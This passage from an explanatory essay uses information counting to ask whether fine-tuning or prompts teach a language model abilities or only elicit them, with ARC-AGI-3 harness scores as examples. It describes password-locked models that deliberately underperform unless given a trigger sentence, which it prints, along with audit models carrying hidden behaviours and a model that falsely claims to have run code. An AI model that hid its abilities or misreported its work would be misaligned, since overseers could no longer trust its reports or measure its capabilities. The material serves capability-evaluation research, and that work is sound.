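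The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had built with hidden behaviours, using training examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. Kane and colleagues then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 15 to 25 per cent of the added weights brought this out fully in Gemma, but not in two control models of similar size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. Training 5 per cent of the weights brought this behaviour to 0.64 of its full-training score, while angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs stayed at zero. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered the false claims about code but none that triggered the other two.

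Comparisons between behaviours are harder to interpret than comparisons between models. Safety training may have made a model resist recommending drugs, so slow learning does not prove that the tendency was absent. Gemma's control behaviours included answering English questions in Greek, which required at least 25 per cent of the weights. The model could hardly have learned Greek in such a short training run, so it must already have known the language and lacked only the tendency to use it. The amount of training needed therefore depends on what the model tends to do as well as on what it can do.

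These experiments also do not limit the information in the way the 13 numbers did. Even in the smallest LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, 5 per cent of the weights is about 150,000 numbers, which can hold 2.4 million bits. A training set of 450 replies, each 200 tokens long at 1.5 bits per token, would contain 135,000 bits and easily fit. The difference between the models must therefore come mainly from how fast they learn. That difference disappears when too few weights are trainable for the model to learn anything, and when all of them are trainable. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they do not claim it is reliable enough for real audits.

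### When fast learning misleads

The EDL also measures how fast a model learns, which the developer can change. Suppose someone uses a much lower learning rate to train the model that already has the ability, so that its surprisal takes 100 examples to fall to 0.4 bits instead of ten. The total EDL is then 80 bits instead of 8. The EDL per example rises from 0.08 bits after ten examples to 0.8 after 100 before it starts to fall. This is the pattern associated with teaching, even though the model already had the ability.

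Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the EDL depends on the training method and say comparisons should keep the method fixed. Even then, the method may suit one model better than another. They defined the measure for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement learning in which 13 numbers were enough.

The EDL can also be low when the examples are long, because Alice sends only the labels and Bob already has the inputs. A training input could contain a 400-token explanation of a method, followed by a question whose answer is one of four letters. If the model was guessing evenly among the letters, that example adds at most about 2 bits to the EDL, although the explanation could carry thousands of bits and training may have put some of them into the weights. Unlike the EDL, the limit on trainable parameters covers everything that reaches the weights, including information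 from the inputs.

Teaching a model something new can also take few bits. If a developer teaches a model a new four-digit code, the model learns about 13 bits, which is close to the 8 bits in the elicitation example. A low count indicates elicitation only if the ability would take many more bits to teach from nothing, and researchers can usually only guess at that number. The count is also low when training fails, because a model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero, as it does with coin tosses.

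Elicitation and teaching differ by degree. Suppose a task requires 1,000 facts, and a model must absorb 5 extra bits for each fact it lacks. A model that lacks all of them absorbs 5,000 bits, one that lacks 10 per cent absorbs 500, and one that lacks 1 per cent absorbs 50. The first model needs teaching and the last needs mostly elicitation, but no particular number of bits separates teaching from elicitation. For a model in between, reporting the number of bits is more informative than choosing one of the two words.

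### Prompts that change no weights

A prompt does not change the weights, so its length limits how much it can teach. A prompt of 12 tokens carries about 208 bits. If 208 bits of new weights cannot contain a method for solving word problems, neither can that prompt.

One could also calculate a version of the EDL for prompts made of worked examples. Suppose a prompt contains eight four-option questions with their answers. Given everything before it, the first answer takes 2 bits, the second takes 1, and the other six take 0.5 each, for a total of 6 bits. If each new answer after the full prompt also takes 0.5 bits, eight new answers would take 4. The excess is 2 bits, so the answers in the prompt did little more than show the model what kind of reply was wanted. The calculation leaves out the questions, just as the EDL leaves out training inputs. It also cannot score a prompt made only of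 instructions, because there are no answers to measure.

A prompt may also fail to bring out an ability that fine-tuning can reach. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares ways to recover an ability from models trained to hide it unless the user supplies a password. Prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models that hid it most robustly. If every short prompt fails, a small update to the weights can further test whether the model has the ability.

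## Should an ability count only if the prompt is far shorter than the solution?

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes the model show it. A prompt that effectively supplies the capability is not reasonable. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can translate words from French to English could reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. They call this account informal and know of no rigorous one.

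Counting bits could give "reasonable" an exact meaning. The simplest proposal is to credit a model with an ability only when the prompt is far shorter than the solution. But "shorter" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different conclusions about which abilities to credit.

### Three versions of the rule

The length rule compares the prompt p directly with the target z. The ability counts if

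|z| / |p| ≥ k,

where the bars count tokens and k is a fixed factor, such as ten. Schwarzschild and colleagues use this kind of test, with the shortest prompt they can find, to decide whether a model has memorised a text. They do not apply it to abilities, so the length rule is a reconstruction.

The share rule uses likelihoods. If S(z) is the surprisal of the target without the prompt and S(z | p) is its surprisal with the prompt, the ability counts if

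[S(z) − S(z | p)] / S(z) ≤ s,

where s is a small share, such as one fifth. The left-hand side is Xie and colleagues' score for human contribution, and Pass uses its numerator as the value of a prompt to a model that answers at once. Neither sets a cut-off for crediting the model, so this rule is a reconstruction too.

The saving rule applies to a whole task with questions xᵢ and answers zᵢ. The ability counts if

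Σᵢ [S(zᵢ | xᵢ) − S(zᵢ | xᵢ, p)] > L(p),

where L(p) is the number of carried bits. This reconstruction turns the two-part comparison into a verdict. The test that Perez and colleagues use for capabilities comes close, but it does not charge for the capability itself, so the dictionary would simply count as helpful.

When the prompt's bits are counted against the bits it saves, the French example gives the desired result. A dictionary of ten thousand entries at 30 bits each takes 300,000 bits. If a model without French needs 10 bits to guess each translation, the dictionary can save at most 100,000 bits on a test that uses every word once, so it fails the rule. The request to imitate a translator has about ten tokens and carries at most 170 bits. If the model knows French and the request saves 10 bits per word, it meets the rule after 18 words.

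A longer test can make the dictionary meet the rule, although the model still knows no French. If the same words recur over 50,000 questions, the dictionary saves 500,000 bits, because the surprisal without it includes the same 10 bits every time a word is repeated. A tester can correct for this by counting each word once. No such correction exists for a prompt that teaches a general method, because the method helps with every new question and eventually saves more bits than the prompt contains.

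### Taking the model away

Some philosophers have argued that even a waterfall could count as playing chess. The water moves in so many ways that someone could match every chess position to a starting state of the water, and the state at the bottom to a good move. Scott Aaronson replied in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the translation between water and chess does all the computing. He proposed comparing a chess program that consults the waterfall with one that does not, and conjectured that the program without the waterfall could always play as well, in about the same time and memory.

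The same comparison works for prompts. A program that only copies its input can replace the model when the prompt contains the whole proof, but not when the prompt is "prove this carefully". *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an example from a test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation released a harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that replays the moves of human players and scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games, so any model connected to it would get a perfect score.

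François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, had proposed a related discount in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone does not measure intelligence. In simplified form, his measure divides the difficulty of what a system learned to do by the sum of its priors and its experience. The priors are the fraction of the shortest solution's Kolmogorov complexity that the system accounts for before it starts to learn the task, so a system that begins with the solution gets little credit for producing it.

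Both arguments support the rule's basic idea, but neither supports a rule about prompt length alone. Chollet also discounts knowledge in the model's weights, which all three versions of the rule take as given. Aaronson's comparison concerns time and memory, and a few lines of search code in a harness contain few bits but can do a lot of computing. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the two best entries explored the games to try to find winning moves by chance, and the better one scored 12.58 per cent.

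### Six cases

The table applies the three versions to six invented cases, with k = 10, s = 1/5 and 17 bits per prompt token. In the proof cases, the theorem is present both with and without the prompt. Each case has one target, so the task has one question under the saving rule.

| Case | Tokens in prompt / target | Bits for target without / with prompt | Length rule | Share rule | Saving rule |
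|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted proof | 510 / 500 | 750 / 2 | no | no | no |
| Poem requested by title | 10 / 200 | 60 / 3 | yes | no | no |
| One four-option question, with a hint | 20 / 1 | 2 / 0.2 | no | no | no |
| Text unlocked by a key | 1 / 500 | 1,000 / 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Proof after a long manual | 5,000 / 500 | 750 / 740 | no | yes | no |
| Proof after a hint naming the method | 5 / 500 | 750 / 743 | yes | yes | no |

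The three rules agree only on the pasted proof and the four-option question. For the four-option question, "no" means the result doesn't show the ability, though the model may well have it. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about their informal definition. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a better prompt.

The poem fails the share rule because the model can predict nearly all of it from the first line. The whole poem therefore takes only 60 bits even without the title. The title removes 57 of those bits, so the prompt seems to account for 95 per cent of the text, even though all the words came from the model. The text unlocked by a key fails for a similar reason. The share rule depends on how much likelier the prompt makes the text, and a one-token trigger can make a text much likelier without containing any of it.

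The manual has the opposite problem, because the model writes a valid proof with or without its house rules about layout and tone. The length and saving rules still count all 5,000 tokens against the model. This is half of Pass's objection to length, that a long prompt can be irrelevant. In this case the tester can easily fix the problem by deleting the manual and running the model again.

The other half of his objection is that a short hint can be decisive. The hint in the table names a method that the model would have chosen by itself in about one run out of 100. It saves about 7 bits but contains 85, so it fails the saving rule on a single theorem and passes only if it saves as much on each of 13 theorems. The two rules that it passes on a single theorem could be too generous. Suppose the five tokens instead named a construction that the model would find by itself only once in a million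 attempts. The hint would save 20 bits, which is less than 3 per cent of the proof's 750, because most of those bits come from the proof's wording.

The problem is clear when the target is a proof checker's verdict. If the model succeeds half the time with the hint and once in a million attempts without it, the surprisal of success falls from about 20 bits to 1. The hint accounts for about 95 per cent of those bits, so it fails the share rule. The length rule doesn't make sense here, because the target is the single word "accept". The model can complete the proof when someone names the construction, but it hasn't shown that it can find the construction itself. Saying only that the model "proved the theorem" leaves out this difference, whichever rule the tester used.

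The share rule is therefore the least suitable of the three for tracing an answer's origin. It gives the wrong result for both texts the model had stored. The length rule does well in the table but compares tokens that may hold very different amounts of information. The saving rule credits the model least often, and its positive results are the hardest to explain away, provided the answers do not repeat one another.

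### Abilities behind a password

Deleting the manual would not help if the model needed it to perform. Greenblatt and colleagues built a simple version of this dependence by training each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they placed before and after the problem. They included a wrong password in four-fifths of the training examples with weak answers, so that the model would not treat just any unusual sentence as the password.

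They did this for programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions, using models with about 7 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password. A single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

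Counting bits may explain much of this difference. At 1.5 bits per token, a 300-token program holds 450 bits, while the answer to a four-option question holds 2, so about 225 such answers hold as much information as one program. A few hundred bits are far too few to teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability, as its makers knew.

Demonstrations were not always necessary. Reinforcement learning, which told the models only whether their answers were right, recovered most of their ability in programming and criticism. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then produced too few correct solutions. In a separate experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. *The Elicitation Game* later applied the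 same idea to models that hid their abilities more robustly.

The two copies of the password have 16 words, or about 20 tokens, and can carry at most 340 bits. A 300-token program is 15 times as long, so it meets the length rule, but a single multiple-choice answer does not. However, the same password was used for all of the roughly 3,090 questions in the validation set. If it saved 1 bit on each, the total saving would be about nine times those 340 bits, which would meet the saving rule. Other passwords worked almost equally well, which is further evidence that the wording did not contain any answers.

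A password could also be very long. Suppose a model is trained to solve problems only after a particular 5,000-token text about gardening. The text can carry 85,000 bits, so at 1 bit per question it would take more than 85,000 questions to meet the saving rule. With k = 10, the length rule would require answers of at least 50,000 tokens. The ability also fails the share rule, because the model doesn't solve the problems without the text. All three rules give the wrong result, because the text contains nothing about the problems.

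A long trigger can carry very little information. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a model that gave strong answers to mathematics problems in English and weak ones to problems in Spanish with a different notation. The choice between these two formats was only one bit, but it affected every word of the problem.

If a long prompt might be a password, the tester can try it with new questions and also reword it. Success on new questions rules out a stored answer key but not a general method. Rewording would probably stop a password from working, but an explanation should still work after a careful paraphrase.

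### Keeping the best of many prompts

A prompt can contain information about the answers even when its writer knows none of them. Suppose someone writes 1,000 prompts at random, tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores determine which prompt is kept, and identifying one prompt out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. In general, keeping the best of N prompts after seeing the scores adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the test.

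Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts supplies about 10 bits, which can raise the score on a short test substantially. If a model guesses at ten four-option questions and its guesses under different prompts are independent, it will average 2.5 correct answers, but the best prompt will usually get seven. On 1,000 such questions, the best prompt would get only about 29 per cent right, because the answer key holds 2,000 bits and the selection still supplies only about 10.

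Under the saving rule, the tester needs to add these selection bits only when the choice concerns something outside the prompt, such as the random seed, the model's settings or the harness. For example, repeating the same prompt 100 times and reporting the best run can add as much as 6.6 bits that the prompt's length does not include. When the choice is among prompts, L(p) already covers everything that a string of that length can contain, including whatever the selection put there. If someone wrote all N candidates in a fixed order before seeing any questions, the tester can instead use log₂ N, which is a tighter limit than L(p).

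To make their results depend less on any one model, Perez and colleagues let the sender choose the best of M models for each block of labels after the first, and add log₂ M bits to the total for each choice. For one dataset they used ten models and nine blocks, so the choices added about 27 bits. Sending that dataset's 10,000 labels, each with three possible values, takes nearly 16,000 bits without a model, so these extra bits hardly affected the result.

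### Where a threshold could come from

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not argue for one correct threshold, because decisions about copyright are always partly subjective. For abilities, the threshold k at least has a minimum safe value, because the prompt must carry fewer bits than the target holds. At 17 bits per prompt token and 1.5 bits per proof token, k must be above 17/1.5, or 11.3, for the 500-token proof, so the factor of ten in the table was slightly too low. For text full of stock phrases, at 0.5 bits per token, k must be above 34.

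*ARC-AGI-3* uses a length threshold with a clear meaning to check that two games are different enough. A pair fails the check if one program can solve both games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each game has a 1,000-bit solution, the joint program can have at most 1,000 bits. The second solution must then add no bits once the first is available, so only games that are nearly identical in this sense fail.

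There is no similar reason to choose any particular share s. One fifth is no easier to defend than one half, and the share falls when the target gets longer, even if the idea in it stays the same.

The saving rule has a natural threshold of zero, because if a prompt saves more bits than it contains, some of the saving must come from elsewhere. A tester can require a margin above zero to guard against luck. By the counting argument for random answer keys, a margin of 10 bits limits false alarms to about 1 in 1,000.

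Whether a prompt meets this threshold still depends on the code used to measure it. The request for the poem carries 170 bits under a uniform code of 17 bits per token, but about 30 at the usual rate for English text. The request saves 57 bits, so the table's "no" becomes a "yes" under the second code. The uniform code is safer because no prompt can hold more information than it allows, but it will reject many prompts that contain little information.

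A language model used to encode the prompt must not have been trained on the answers. If it had been trained on the proof, it might encode a prompt containing that proof in 60 bits, and the tested model would then get credit for copying. One solution is to encode the prompt with the tested model itself. A pasted proof then takes about as many bits to encode as it can save, because both numbers come from the same model. That model must also stay fixed, because further training can change both the length of the prompt in bits and the surprisal of the answers.

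### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same 55 unpublished games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817. The Standard harness carries only Astra's own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, and summarises long histories instead of dropping parts of them.

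The games use a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of a good human player's action count to the model's, with a small allowance for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25 per cent.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's system prompt, which has only 40 words. It tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves, but it contains no winning moves. At about 45 tokens, it can carry at most 765 bits. The designers aimed to accept a level only if random play solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts, so winning such a level takes at least 13.3 bits. Opening levels can be easier, and random play solves one of them once in 355 attempts. Each of the 55 games has at least five later levels, so winning everything takes more than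 3,600 bits. Even a score of 62.7 per cent requires completing enough levels to need over 2,000 bits, so the prompt could not contain the winning moves in either case.

A complete count would also have to include the harness's code and any instructions in it, because a strategy can be in the software instead of the prompt. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while studying three public games. On a variant of another game, it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On a different game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness. The designers conclude that such results depend on whether a handcrafted strategy happens to suit the game.

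The information that Astra keeps between moves is different because it comes from the game and Astra's own reasoning, and nobody wrote it in advance. One frame of the game has 4,096 cells in 16 possible colours and can hold 16,384 bits, so a few hundred frames can hold millions. The frames are the test's questions, which no version of the rule counts toward the prompt's length. Counting Astra's notes or reasoning would treat the model's own work as outside help.

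OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports this reading for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Choosing whether each of two settings is on or off supplies only 2 bits, which is too little to describe the rules of 25 games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ordinary users of its products benefit from the same settings.

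ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness and used the best of the six scores as the headline score. Choosing one of six levels adds only 2.6 bits to the count. With the Provider Adapter, the lowest score was still 96.7 per cent, so the choice of level cannot explain the result. The choice matters more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

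Under the saving rule, both scores would count as Astra's own, unless the Provider Adapter contains unseen instructions about these games. The 37-point gap shows how much Astra's performance depends on access to its own earlier reasoning. Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness.

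A count of prompt bits would also miss whatever the model learned in training. The designers saw a sign of such learning when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC test, where numbers stand for colours. Its reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colours.

ARC Prize promises in its testing policy that no test-taker, human or machine, will benefit from extra information, strategy or answers. It publishes the model's settings, the cost, the harness and replays of the games with its results, but not the number of bits in the prompt or the harness. The testing code is public, so anyone could count its bits. The summaries and private reasoning depend on OpenAI's systems, and only OpenAI could count the bits in any instructions there.
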